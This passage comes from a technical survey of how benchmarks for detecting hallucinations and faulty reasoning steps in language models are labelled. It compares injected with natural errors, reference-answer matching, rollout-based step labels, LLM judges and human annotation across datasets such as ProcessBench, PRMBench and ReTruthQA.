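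Their review did improve the labels for training. A detector trained on the reviewed data found 76.7% of the faulty steps and raised a false alarm on 2.1% of clean chains, compared with 70.1% and 5.6% for one trained on unreviewed data. However, the test labels had been through the same review, which gives an advantage to the detector trained on reviewed data.

The risk of errors in the starting traces depends on how the builder chose them. PRM800K's human step labels protect well against such errors. Checking that the final answer matches the reference protects much less, since a trace like C would pass. In MedPRMBench, 2,789 of the 6,500 test questions come from model-written chains that passed this kind of filter, though physician review may also catch their errors.

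A record can also be accurate without describing a hallucination. In 758 of PRMBench's items, the injected fault is a redundant step, which Song and colleagues say does not affect correctness. None of the three definitions of hallucination covers redundant steps, so anyone using PRMBench to test hallucination detectors should probably leave those items out.

### Injected and natural errors in question answering

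Even with perfect records, injected errors may be easier or harder to detect than natural ones. The most striking comparison uses question answering with reference documents rather than reasoning traces. Chen and colleagues tested the same kinds of detector on three datasets. In HaluEval, GPT-3.5-turbo was instructed to write incorrect answers, while RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ contain natural hallucinations labelled by people. The scores are F1.

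| Detector | HaluEval (injected) | RAGTruth (natural) | TRIVIA+ (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on each set's own training items | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.663 |
| LLM judge (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.694 |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares several sampled answers (using Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.869 | 0.346 | 0.675 |

All three detectors did best on HaluEval. The fine-tuned detector beat the LLM judge, which had no training on any of the sets, by 17 points on HaluEval and 5 on RAGTruth, but lost by 3 on TRIVIA+. HaluEval's training items therefore seem to contain some regularity that a model can learn and use to identify hallucinations. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they plotted another language model's representations of the answers. HaluEval's hallucinations were separate from its correct answers, while in the other two sets the two kinds of answer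 were mixed.

These results can't prove that injection is the cause, because the sets also differ in other ways. HaluEval's questions require combining facts from several passages, RAGTruth's come from web searches, and TRIVIA+ draws on several sources, including medical documents. One model wrote HaluEval's hallucinations, while six models contributed to RAGTruth and three to TRIVIA+. HaluEval is also much larger, with about 20,000 items to TRIVIA+'s 3,224, so the fine-tuned detector had more training data. Human labels also contain mistakes, which limit the score that even an excellent detector can reach.

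Neither the share of hallucinated items nor document length is enough to explain the gap. F1 rises with the share of hallucinated items, which is 50% in HaluEval and 29% in RAGTruth. But the fine-tuned detector wrongly flagged only about one in a thousand correct answers on HaluEval, so its F1 there would still be above 0.99 if the share were 29%. HaluEval's documents average 344 characters and TRIVIA+'s average 9,300, but the detector's F1 was only 0.725 even on TRIVIA+ items with documents under 1,000 characters.

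### Surface cues

A surface cue is a feature of the text that correlates with the label but has no bearing on whether the reasoning is right, such as length, a turn of phrase, or a change in style where an editing model's text begins. A detector that has learned such cues will do well on any benchmark built the same way, but may do badly on natural errors. Such cues could explain the HaluEval score, although the results don't show whether the detector used any, or which ones.

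Reasoning benchmarks show some similar signs. Zheng, Wang and colleagues trained a detector on their own injected errors, starting from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It scored 86.6 on their test set, while the best untrained detector, GPT-5.4, scored 75.4. The small model found slightly fewer of the faulty steps (75.7% against 79.0%), but it scored higher because it accepted 95.2% of the correct steps in the edited chains, while GPT-5.4 accepted 74.3%. It may have learned what the physicians count as an error, but it may also have learned to recognise steps that no model had edited.

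The medical benchmark offers one indirect test. The trained detector found 81% of the errors in expert-written chains and 69% of those in model-written chains. Zheng, Wang and colleagues infer that the detector does more than recognise corrupted model-written text. However, a language model made the edits in both cases, and its style would stand out more in an expert's prose than in another model's, which could also explain why the detector found more of the errors in expert chains. The two groups also come from different question collections, so the gap may have nothing to do with style.

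The type of edit may also affect detection. The same detector found 97.5% of the steps where an edit had altered a number, but only 53.4% of those with a missing prerequisite. Deleting a step leaves no new wording behind, and a missing prerequisite is also a subtler error. Either difference could explain the gap, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

Some injected errors are conspicuous because of their content. Among Li and colleagues' six types, fabrications were by far the easiest for general-purpose models to find. Claude 3 Haiku's F1 works out at about 0.97 for fabrications and no more than 0.50 for any other type. The example fabrications in the prompt include an imaginary treaty of 1875 that set up an international postal system. A sentence like that in a maths solution would look suspicious even to a reader who couldn't check it.

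An easy way to look for surface cues is to train a detector that sees each step without the question or the earlier steps. It might still recognise a false fact or a wrong sum, but it can't check whether a step contradicts the question. If it flags such contradictions nearly as well as a detector that sees the full context, the wording of the steps is revealing which ones are wrong.

### Natural and injected errors in mathematics

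Comparing within a single subject removes some of the confounds. Li and colleagues did this with questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Besides their injected set, they had ChatGPT solve MATH problems normally, and five experts labelled the errors in its solutions. The experts selected 50 solutions for each of the six error types, with a kappa of 0.79.

Detectors showed similar strengths on the injected and natural errors. FG-PRM, the detector that Li and colleagues trained on injected errors, was the best at finding steps that contradicted the question or an earlier step. It trailed ChatGPT and Claude on false facts and fabrications, which Li and colleagues attributed to its smaller size and more limited knowledge. For contradictions of the question, its F1 was 0.49 on the injected errors and 0.53 on the natural ones, so it did no worse outside its training conditions.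 However, the natural set has only 300 solutions, and each had to contain an error of one of the six types that the injection method can produce. Other kinds of error therefore had little chance of lowering the score.

Many process reward models have scores on both ProcessBench and PRMBench, which makes a larger comparison possible. Zheng, Wang and colleagues collected these scores for nine models trained on mathematics and ran the missing tests themselves.

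| Process reward model | PRMBench (injected errors) | ProcessBench (natural errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 65.5 | 73.1 |
| Pure-PRM-7B | 65.3 | 56.7 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 65.1 | 42.1 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 61.1 | 36.4 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 60.1 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 58.3 | 56.5 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 54.4 | 28.4 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 54.2 | 26.6 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 47.0 | 31.5 |

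The two benchmarks rank the models in much the same order, with a Spearman's rank correlation of 0.85 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). This is good evidence that testing with injected errors can identify the better detectors, at least among models of this kind. The sizes of the gaps between models are less reliable. Skywork-PRM-7B is almost level with the leader on PRMBench but 31 points behind on ProcessBench. The benchmarks use different formulas, so their scores are not directly comparable, but someone who looked only at PRMBench would still think the two models were about equally good.

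Injected errors aren't always easier to detect. Zheng, Wang and colleagues also ran their medical detector on both maths benchmarks. It found 53.1% of the errors in ProcessBench and 24.7% of those in PRMBench, while accepting over 95% of correct steps in each. The logic errors in Chi and Wang's traces are also hard for some models. On 100 of these traces, GPT-4o located the first error 16% of the time and Gemini 3.1 located it 82.5% of the time. HaluEval's near-perfect score may therefore be due more to how its builders prompted for wrong answers than to injection in general.

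A result from Song and colleagues looks worse for injected errors. They used seven process reward models to pick the best of eight solutions to each problem, all written normally by another model. The models' success rates had almost no correlation (−0.05) with their PRMBench scores. Math-Shepherd did worse than random guessing on PRMBench but was the second best at picking solutions. Song and colleagues conclude that a model can be good at choosing right answers while missing faulty steps. The result could also mean that GPT-4o's edits don't resemble the errors that spoil real solutions. But the success rates all lay between 72.7% and 75.1%, and with differences that small, a correlation near zero is weak evidence for either view.

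### Where injected errors are useful

Injection is most useful for studying one type of error while holding everything else fixed. Natural errors of different types tend to occur in different problems, so a low score on one type may only mean that those problems were harder. Zheng, Wang and colleagues could test the effect of training on a particular type by removing every example of it, then comparing the result with a run in which they removed the same number of similar examples of other types. Keeping the examples of missed safety checks raised the detector's success on that type by 20 points, but also raised the share of clean chains with a false alarm by 1.6 points. Collecting enough natural examples for such an experiment would be very difficult.

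Injected errors also make good regression tests, which developers rerun after every change to a system to check that nothing has broken. If last month's detector caught a wrong sum in a trace and this month's misses it, the developer has found a regression, even though the error was artificial. A regression test set needs accurate records, but it doesn't need to match the mix of errors in real use.

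In some fields, builders have little alternative to injecting errors. A missed allergy check, for example, may be rare in a model's output but dangerous, and recognising one takes a doctor's time. With injection, builders can produce hundreds of examples and ask doctors only to review them.

Training on injected errors can also help detectors find natural ones. Zheng, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on injected medical errors, with no maths examples, and its ProcessBench score rose from 10.8 to 55.3. Part of that gain could come from learning to give verdicts in the required form, since an untrained model may notice errors but report them badly. When the two versions accepted correct steps at the same rate on PRMBench, the trained one found 24.7% of the errors and the untrained one found about 8%. The gain also depended heavily on the starting model. A version built on Llama-3.1-8B had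 the highest score on the medical benchmark, 87.2, but reached only 25.2 on ProcessBench.

Other attempts at transfer gave smaller gains. Chi and Wang's logic errors raised a Llama model's ProcessBench score from 4.1 to 19.2, which is still poor. Li and colleagues used their detector to choose among 64 normal solutions to each MATH problem. It chose correctly 58% of the time, compared with 53% for a process reward model trained on human step labels and 48% for a majority vote. A detector trained on the same injected errors, but with steps labelled only as right or wrong, chose correctly 54% of the time. Most of the benefit, then, came from labelling the type of each error, which is already known when errors are injected.

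None of this shows how a score on injected medical errors relates to performance on a model's real medical mistakes. Zheng, Wang and colleagues say their constructed errors may be distributed differently from natural ones, and propose having physicians label natural errors to find out. Even a few hundred physician-labelled traces, from the same models on the same questions, would test this better than any comparison between HaluEval and TRIVIA+.

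## Labelling when a reference answer exists

Natural errors have no injection record, so a person or an automated method has to find them. When the questions have reference answers, benchmark builders can start by comparing each trace's final answer with the reference. This takes little effort, but it can be hard to tell whether the two answers match, and even when they clearly do, the steps may be unsound.

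### Recognising a match

The simplest rule is to accept an answer only if it exactly matches the reference string. If the reference is "12", the answer "12" passes, while "twelve" and "12 years" fail. Builders can avoid some of these failures by fixing the form of the answer in advance. For their test set ReTruthQA, Sun and colleagues told the models to put the final answer in a marked box, where a program can find it. Exact matching then works well for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but less well for names and phrases, which can be written in many correct ways.

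A similarity score tolerates some variation in wording. ROUGE-L, a common example, uses the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Suppose the reference is "12 years". The correct answer "There were 12 years between the two events" scores 0.40, because six of its eight words are missing from the reference. The wrong answer "11 years" scores 0.50. Any threshold that accepts the first answer also accepts the second. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so it can recognise synonyms, but it still measures resemblance, not truth.

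An entailment model is trained to judge whether one text supports another. The builder gives it the reference as the premise and the answer being checked as the hypothesis, and counts the answer as hallucinated if the estimated probability of support is too low. The most flexible option is an LLM judge that is given the question, the reference and the answer. Zheng and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct in this way to check the final answers for ProcessBench.

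Researchers who test hallucination detectors on question answering have made different choices among these methods. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) lists some of their rules. Qiu and Miikkulainen accept an answer if its ROUGE-L score is above 0.3. Yin and colleagues require at least 0.5 in their main experiments, and use a threshold of 0.3 and an entailment model as checks. Farquhar and colleagues ask GPT-4 whether a sentence-length answer means the same as the reference. The same answer could therefore be labelled a hallucination in one evaluation and correct in another.

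### Supported by the reference, or correct

These rules all compare an answer with a reference, but a builder may want to know whether the answer is true. Valjakka and colleagues treat these as separate criteria. Let $a$ be the answer, $R$ the set of reference answers and $c$ a single claim in $a$. The notation $R \models c$ means that the reference supports the claim, and $R \models \neg c$ means that it contradicts the claim. A label of 1 means "hallucinated".

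$$y_{\text{faith}}(a,R) = \mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, c \in \text{claims}(a) : R \not\models c\right]$$

$$y_{\text{fact}}(a,R) = \mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, c \in \text{claims}(a) : R \models \neg c \ \lor\ \big(\text{verifiable}(c) \land \neg\,\text{true}(c)\big)\right]$$

Under the first criterion, reference faithfulness, an answer is a hallucination if it makes even one claim that the reference does not support. Under the second, factual correctness, it is a hallucination only if it contradicts the reference or gets a specific detail wrong, such as a name or date.

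To apply the formulas to trace A, suppose the reference is a short worked solution that gives the years 1957 and 1969 and the answer 12.

| Trace | Faithfulness label | Correctness label |
|---|---|---|
| Trace A | 0 | 0 |
| Trace A, adding that Sputnik 1 took off from Kazakhstan (true) | 1 | 0 |
| Trace A, adding that Sputnik 1 took off from Ukraine (false) | 1 | 1 |
| Trace B | 1 | 1 |

The criteria give different labels only in the second row, where the trace contains a true detail that the reference leaves out. But few reference answers are worked solutions. If the reference is just "12", it supports neither of the dates, so even the plain trace A gets a faithfulness label of 1. If the faithfulness criterion were applied strictly to whole traces, almost any written reasoning would count as a hallucination.

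Valjakka and colleagues tested how much the choice matters on short answers to factual questions, not on reasoning traces. They drew 300 questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (whose questions require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (whose questions invite common misconceptions). Three small open models each answered every question, giving 900 answers. One annotator labelled them all for factual correctness, checking the reference first, then outside sources if the reference did not settle a claim. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of them, and the two agreed on 271 (Cohen's kappa 0.808).

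Seven LLM judges then labelled the same answers under different prompts. The faithfulness prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference did not support, and ruled out the use of outside knowledge. The correctness prompt specified that a claim does not contradict the reference just by being absent from it, and allowed additional correct details. The table shows the kappa between four of the judges and the first annotator, with the value under the faithfulness prompt before the arrow and the value under the correctness prompt after it.

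| Judge | Answers by Llama-3-8B | Answers by Gemma-2-9B | Answers by Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.306 → 0.779 | 0.240 → 0.766 | 0.021 → 0.619 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.530 → 0.756 | 0.498 → 0.770 | 0.194 → 0.626 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.712 → 0.764 | 0.740 → 0.764 | 0.693 → 0.706 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.370 → 0.303 | 0.227 → 0.470 | 0.278 → 0.218 |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 Mistral answers that the annotator had found correct. It missed no hallucinations, but that is expected of a judge that flags nearly every answer. GPT-5.4 did roughly what the prompt asked, so the false flags are hard to blame on the model. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the annotator much more closely under the same prompt, apparently because it read the definition less literally. A benchmark builder who tried only Claude might never notice that the prompt was unsuitable.

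The correctness prompt was also longer and included a decision tree, which alone could have helped. To check, Valjakka and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a structured version of the faithfulness prompt and a terse version of the correctness prompt. The added structure made no detectable difference, but switching the criterion from faithfulness to correctness helped with both terse and structured prompts. They also removed the extra details from answers judged under the faithfulness prompt, and the share of correct answers flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. Extra detail therefore explains many of these false flags, though evidently not all of them.

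Even with the better definition in the correctness prompt, Llama-3-8B, the weakest judge, missed 117 of the 153 hallucinations in Mistral's answers. It had applied the same rule correctly to a few simple test cases, so the problem may be missing factual knowledge rather than the rule itself. The reference doesn't cover the disputed claims, so the judge has to label them as if it had no reference.

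The other automatic methods did worse than the best judges. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, the entailment model had a kappa of at most 0.053 on each of the three sets of answers, and nearly all its mistakes were flagging correct answers. ROUGE-L reached a kappa between 0.35 and 0.47 after the researchers tuned its threshold on part of the human labels. The best thresholds were between 0.03 and 0.07, about a tenth of those in the published rules. The answers were often full sentences while the references were only a few words, so a threshold of 0.5 would have flagged many more correct answers.

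Valjakka and colleagues conclude that every automatic method agreed with the annotator substantially less than a second person did. That seems too strong for the best judges. The 95% confidence interval for the human kappa runs from 0.729 to 0.879. With the correctness prompt, the kappas for GPT-5.4, GPT-5-mini and Claude all fall inside this interval on the Llama and Gemma answers, but below it on the Mistral answers. The human labels also come from one person, so some of the judges' apparent mistakes may be the annotator's.

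A similar test on reasoning traces could well show a larger effect, because a trace contains many more claims that a short reference answer omits. Until someone runs that test, a benchmark builder can at least state the criterion in the judge's prompt and compare the judge's verdicts with a small set of human labels made under the same criterion.

### Why a right answer does not certify the steps

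Even a perfect answer-matcher would pass trace C, despite its two wrong dates. The effect on a benchmark depends on how common such traces are. The human labels in ProcessBench give the best-known estimate of this.

Zheng and colleagues took problems from four collections, ranging from grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) to olympiad mathematics (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH), and had twelve open models solve them. Some models broke their solutions into many fragments and others wrote long paragraphs, so the researchers had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct divide all the solutions into steps again. They dropped any solution whose final answer changed during this. They then sampled from the rest so that half the solutions had right answers and half had wrong ones, and so that neither the strongest nor the weakest models supplied too many.

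The annotators had doctoral-level mathematical training and had passed an examination, but they hesitated over problems they did not know how to solve, which made them slower and less accurate. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave them the reference solutions, but told them to check every step of the model's own solution. Three experts labelled each solution. If they did not all choose the same first error, or all find none, a fourth expert and, if needed, a fifth also labelled it until three agreed. The researchers discarded solutions on which no three experts agreed, which removed about 30% of the material.

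| Collection | Solutions with a right answer | Of these, with a faulty step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

Across ProcessBench's four collections, 521 of the 1,700 solutions with right answers contain an error. Labelling by final answer alone would have marked those 521 as sound and missed 23% of all the faulty solutions. The published set contains no solutions that reach a wrong answer through sound steps, because Zheng and colleagues removed them. Such cases made up less than 1% of the material, and a wrong reference answer or an overlooked error could explain them.

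The shares in the table may be too low. Among the Omni-MATH solutions that were kept, the first three expert annotators agreed unanimously on 47.8% of the faulty ones and 80.1% of the sound ones. To agree that a solution was faulty, they also had to pick the same step. The discarded 30% therefore probably contained a higher proportion of faulty solutions than those that were kept. The shares could also be too high, because an annotator who has a reference solution may distrust a valid but unusual method. Voting does little to correct this if all the annotators have read the same reference solution.

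The rate of flawed reasoning in right-answer solutions rose with problem difficulty for all twelve models, and no model's rate was notably higher than the others'. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports the same rise after people checked right-answer solutions by a single model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. A builder who labels by final answer can therefore expect the most mislabelled traces on the hardest questions, which are also the most useful for testing strong detectors.

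### Rollout labels

Expert labels for thousands of traces are expensive, and rollouts are a way of getting step labels from nothing more than the reference answer. A model called the completer finishes the trace several times from step $t$, and if it often reaches the reference answer, the steps so far are presumably sound. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, give two versions of the label. With $K$ completions, final answers $a^{(1)}, \dots, a^{(K)}$ and the reference answer $a^*$,

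$$\hat{y}^{\,\text{soft}}_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\left(a^{(k)} = a^*\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\,\text{hard}}_t = \max_{k}\ \mathbf{1}\left(a^{(k)} = a^*\right)$$

The soft label is the share of completions that succeed. The hard label is 1, meaning "correct", if at least one succeeds.

Both labels measure whether the completer can still get the right answer, so they can be wrong about the step itself in two ways. A capable completer may notice a faulty step, repair it and succeed, so the faulty step is marked right. A completer may also fail after a sound step because the rest of the problem is too hard for it, so the sound step is marked wrong.

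The first problem can be severe even with a strict rule. Sun and colleagues count a step as the point of failure in ReTruthQA if more than 90% of 16 rollouts from it go wrong, which means at least 15. Suppose that a step is faulty but the completer repairs it 20% of the time. The chance of at least 15 failures is then

$$0.8^{16} + 16 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^{15} \approx 0.028 + 0.113 = 0.141$$

The rule flags this step only about 14% of the time. It may instead flag a later step that builds on the error, because that step may be harder to repair. This would place the error too late in the trace.

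The next table gives the chance that a step is marked wrong under this rule and under a common alternative, in which all eight rollouts must fail. The calculation treats the rollouts as independent.

| Completer's success rate from the step | At least 15 of 16 fail | All 8 fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 66% |
| 10% | 51% | 43% |
| 20% | 14% | 17% |
| 50% | under 0.1% | 0.4% |

Each row applies equally to a faulty step that the completer sometimes repairs and to a sound step in a problem it seldom solves. At a 10% success rate, the first rule would mark about half of the steps of each kind as faulty. More rollouts would measure the success rate more precisely, but they would not show whether the step was faulty or sound.

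Trace C poses a further difficulty. After step 1, which gives 1958 for Sputnik 1, most completions would supply the right year for the Moon landing, 1969, and reach 11, so rollouts would rightly mark step 1 as wrong. After step 2, which wrongly gives 1970 for the landing, the completions would subtract 1958 from 1970 and reach the correct answer, 12, so step 2 would pass. Builders often save money with a binary search, which tests a step in the middle of the trace and then searches only the earlier or later half. On trace C, the search would start at step 2, which would pass, then move to step 3, which would also pass, and report no error. It would miss the errors because binary search assumes that a trace never recovers after an error, and trace C does.

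Using fewer rollouts would save a meaningful amount of money. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *SCAN* that even a ten-step solution requires 80 completions at eight rollouts per step.

One remedy is to divide the completer's success rate after a step by its success rate on the question alone. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025) marks a step as wrong if this ratio is 0.5 or less. The paper weights each completion by the probability the completer assigned it, but plain percentages show the idea. If the completer solves the question 80% of the time from the start and 20% of the time after a faulty step, the ratio is 0.25 and the step is marked wrong. If it solves the question only 30% of the time from the start, the same 20% gives a ratio of 0.67 and the faulty step passes. Sun, Du and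 colleagues also checked 1,000 steps that people had already labelled. Some of the steps labelled wrong still led to at least one correct completion, so the usual rule would have passed them.

### Rollouts, judges and people compared

In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues compared three label sources by training a process reward model on each and testing it on ProcessBench. The first two models trained on the same 860,000 solutions, with steps labelled by rollouts for one and by an LLM judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, for the other. The third trained on about 264,000 human-labelled samples from PRM800K. The first three columns of scores show F1 on ProcessBench, and the last shows average accuracy when each model picked the best of eight solutions to a problem.

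| Source of training labels | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of four collections | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| LLM judge | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Only the comparison between rollouts and the judge isolates the effect of the labels. The human-labelled data also contain different problems and solutions, so the ten-point gap between the judge and human labels can't be attributed to the labels alone. But the human-labelled set was less than a third of the size, so its lead is not due to more data.

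Rollout labels did best on the easy problems and worst on the hard ones. On Omni-MATH, the model trained on them recognised only 54.4% of the sound solutions, compared with 95.4% for the model trained on the judge's labels. This fits the second bias of rollouts, because the completer often fails after sound steps in hard problems, and a detector trained on the resulting labels learns to mark those steps as wrong. The model trained on rollout labels also located fewer of the errors, 12.1% against 22.3%.

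The order is reversed in the last column, where the task is to pick solutions with right answers. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the test, which rewards a model for choosing a right answer even when the steps behind it are faulty. The three scores span only one point, however, and a simple majority vote among the eight solutions scored 66.2, higher than all three. A detector trained on rollout labels rarely locates the error in traces like C, which reach a right answer through faulty steps. ProcessBench contains 521 such solutions. A model trained on Math-Shepherd, an earlier public set of rollout labels, located the error in 3.8% of them, averaged over the four collections, while the same base model trained on PRM800K located it in 38.2%.

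Zhang and colleagues also kept only the solutions for which rollouts and the judge agreed on where the first error was, about 40% of the total. The two methods labelled the other 60% or so differently, so a benchmark built with one would be rather different from one built with the other. Training on the 40% worked about as well as training on everything the judge had labelled.

Training results are indirect evidence about label quality, because a model can learn something useful from noisy data. Xie and colleagues measured the noise directly by having seven Qwen models, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, produce hard rollout labels for steps that people had already labelled in PRM800K's test set. The models' labels matched the human ones between 61% and 67% of the time. Larger models were no better, with 63% agreement for the 32-billion-parameter model and 66% for a mathematical model of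 1.5 billion parameters.

Ding and colleagues ran rollouts on ProcessBench with four completers and compared the position of the first error with the human label. When the rollouts placed the error too early, the completer was usually one that rarely solved that question. When a stronger Qwen completer placed it too late, it could usually solve the question, so it had been repairing the mistake for some steps before it failed. Replacing a weak completer with a strong one therefore replaces a bias towards early placement with a bias towards late placement. On questions a completer solved reliably, it tended to miss the labelled position by only a step or so, generally on the late side.

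Two methods remove some of this noise. Xie and colleagues had a language model read the successful completions and discard those that explicitly corrected the step being labelled. Agreement with the human labels rose to between 67% and 71%. This filter does not help when the completer fails after a correct step. Ding and colleagues instead adjusted the labels for how often the completer solves each question, and their detector's ProcessBench score rose from 19.9 to 59.1. With more data, it scored higher than a detector trained on PRM800K.

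Rollout labels, suitably cleaned, may be good enough to train on, but a benchmark needs more accurate labels. A model may learn to ignore one wrong label among many thousands of training examples. In a test set, a wrong label counts against every detector that gets the item right. Rollout labels differ from human labels on three steps in ten, which makes them a poor basis for scoring a detector step by step. The disagreements also cluster on hard problems and on errors that a model can repair.

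### How ReTruthQA combines the methods

Sun and colleagues define a hallucination as a persuasive reasoning trace with a wrong conclusion. To select hallucinations for ReTruthQA, they filtered traces with rollouts, then an LLM judge, then human reviewers, and each stage removed traces that didn't fit the definition.

The source questions were mathematics problems, graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and 1,000 questions that require combining facts from several documents. Two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, wrote 20 reasoning traces for each question. A program split each trace into steps at line breaks and at words such as "wait" and "however", which often mark a change of direction.

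The first stage, the rollout rule, counts a trace as hallucinated only if, from some step onward, more than 90% of 16 rollouts fail. A binary search looks for that step. The rule is meant to remove accidental slips, which the model would probably not repeat if it continued from the same point. Because a model can guess the right letter on a science question, a science trace with a right answer counts as truthful only if over 90% of new rollouts also succeed. This check removes many lucky guesses, but trace C would still pass, because continuing from its two wrong dates gives 12.

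In the second stage, Sun and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini to rate the reasoning in the wrong-answer traces from 0 to 1, and drop traces whose reasoning is plainly illogical. But they prompt it to judge both whether the reasoning is sound and whether it leads to a correct solution, so it should also give a low rating to an otherwise orderly trace if it detects a false date. The filter may therefore remove some of the hallucinations the benchmark was meant to contain, namely those GPT-4o-mini can detect. This could affect how LLM judges rank against other detectors.

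In the last stage, two human annotators with at least an undergraduate background in computer science read the borderline traces under a time limit. They had three minutes for a question that combines several documents, five for mathematics and eight for science. If an annotator found no error in that time, the trace counted as judged correct. If it was actually wrong, it went into the benchmark as a hallucination, on the grounds that it had misled a reader. This stage is meant to remove errors that a reader spots quickly.

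The time limits look too short for that purpose. Sun and colleagues based them on a reading speed of 200 to 300 words a minute and a typical length of 2,000 to 3,000 words. At those rates, a trace takes about 7 to 15 minutes to read. An annotator with three minutes would often not reach the faulty step, and a trace that nobody finished reading would then count as persuasive. The limits may fairly approximate how a hurried user reads, but the resulting labels can't distinguish a well-hidden error from one that appears late in the trace.

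| Stage | Meant to remove | May also let through or remove |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | Accidental slips; lucky guesses in science | Lets through right answers from wrong steps |
| GPT-4o-mini | Muddled reasoning | Removes persuasive errors that GPT-4o-mini recognises |
| Timed readers | Errors that people spot quickly | Lets through obvious errors late in a long trace |

This leaves 2,144 traces for 329 questions, including only 184 of the 1,000 multi-document questions. The test in which a detector judges one trace at a time uses one hallucinated and one truthful trace per question, so it had to exclude questions that the models always or never answered correctly.

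Some of the mathematics traces labelled truthful in ReTruthQA very probably contain errors. A trace with a right answer seems to count as truthful unless it was among the borderline cases that people read. Zheng and colleagues found a faulty step in 18.8% of right-answer solutions to MATH problems, and ReTruthQA draws on the same collection, though its traces come from different models, so the rate may be higher or lower. Under Sun and colleagues' definition, these traces are not hallucinations because they reach the right answer, but a detector that looks for wrong steps would still be penalised for flagging them.

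ReTruthQA and ProcessBench also used human readers for nearly opposite purposes. ProcessBench's experts marked where the reasoning was wrong, with the reference solution in front of them and up to four colleagues to confirm or dispute their findings. ReTruthQA tested whether the reasoning fooled its readers, who had only a few timed minutes to judge it. A detector could therefore do well on one benchmark and badly on the other even if every label in both were correct.

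## Labelling when no reference answer exists

Suppose the Moon-landing question came without its reference answer, 12. To label trace B, a labeller would have to look up when Sputnik 1 launched. That takes longer than comparing 11 with 12, but a labeller who looks up every date also catches the two errors in trace C.

For several kinds of question, benchmark builders have no reference answer that settles every label. An open-ended question, such as why the Soviet Union reached orbit first, has many good answers. A proof question states the conclusion in advance, so a sound proof and a flawed one can end with the same line. Even in an ordinary maths problem, the reference answer checks only the last step, so somebody still has to judge the others.

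Some benchmarks have only a partial reference. The questions in DeltaBench come with solutions, or with test cases for code, and He and colleagues used automatic checks to select traces with wrong final answers before anyone read them. For Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues gave their annotators the official olympiad solutions. Neither kind of reference is enough to determine whether a particular step is sound, because a model may take a different route from the official solution.

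Some requests, such as those for a story, have no true answer. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, present AuthenHallu, a benchmark of 400 real conversations between people and language models. They grouped users' questions by topic and dropped the groups that mainly asked for stories or code, because such output is hard to evaluate objectively. This removed nearly half of the 48,000 conversations that had passed their earlier filters. So even a benchmark without reference answers can favour questions whose answers can be checked.

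### How people label the steps

Annotators for Hard2Verify could accept a step only if its calculation was right, it followed from earlier correct steps, and any theorem it used applied. If a model wrote that a second case followed by a similar argument, the annotator had to confirm that the argument worked for that case. The guidelines described the official solution as one valid approach among possibly many.

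Pandit and colleagues first labelled three solutions themselves, then went over sample labels with the annotators and revised the guidelines. Each of the 200 solutions went through one round of grading and three of review. The annotators could use the internet, Python, Mathematica and language models. On average, grading took 90 minutes per solution and reviewing took another 63, for a total of about 510 hours, or 16 minutes per step.

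DeltaBench covers more traces, at about $15 each. Three annotators labelled each trace, two junior reviewers checked their work, and five specialists made spot checks. For every faulty section, the annotators had to identify the first wrong step, explain the error and correct it, which made it harder for them to reject a section on a vague suspicion. If the $15 covers all three annotators, each earned at most $5 for working through about 4,400 tokens, so they probably spent far less time on a trace than the Hard2Verify annotators spent on a solution.

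Ren and colleagues chose fully manual labelling for AuthenHallu to avoid noise or bias from automated methods. Three annotators independently labelled the first 200 conversations, and the lead annotator settled their disagreements. One annotator then labelled the other 200 alone.

| | Hard2Verify | DeltaBench | AuthenHallu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 200 solutions, 1,860 steps | 1,236 traces, about 16 sections each | 800 answers in 400 conversations |
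| Annotators | 52, of whom 35 have a graduate degree | 74 with a master's degree or doctorate | 3 with undergraduate degrees in computing fields |
| People per item | One grading round, three review rounds | Three annotators, two reviewers, spot checks | Three for half the items, one for the rest |
| Time or cost per item | 90 minutes to grade, 63 to review | About $15 | Unpaid |
| Agreement figure | Not given | Not given | Fleiss's kappa 0.591 |

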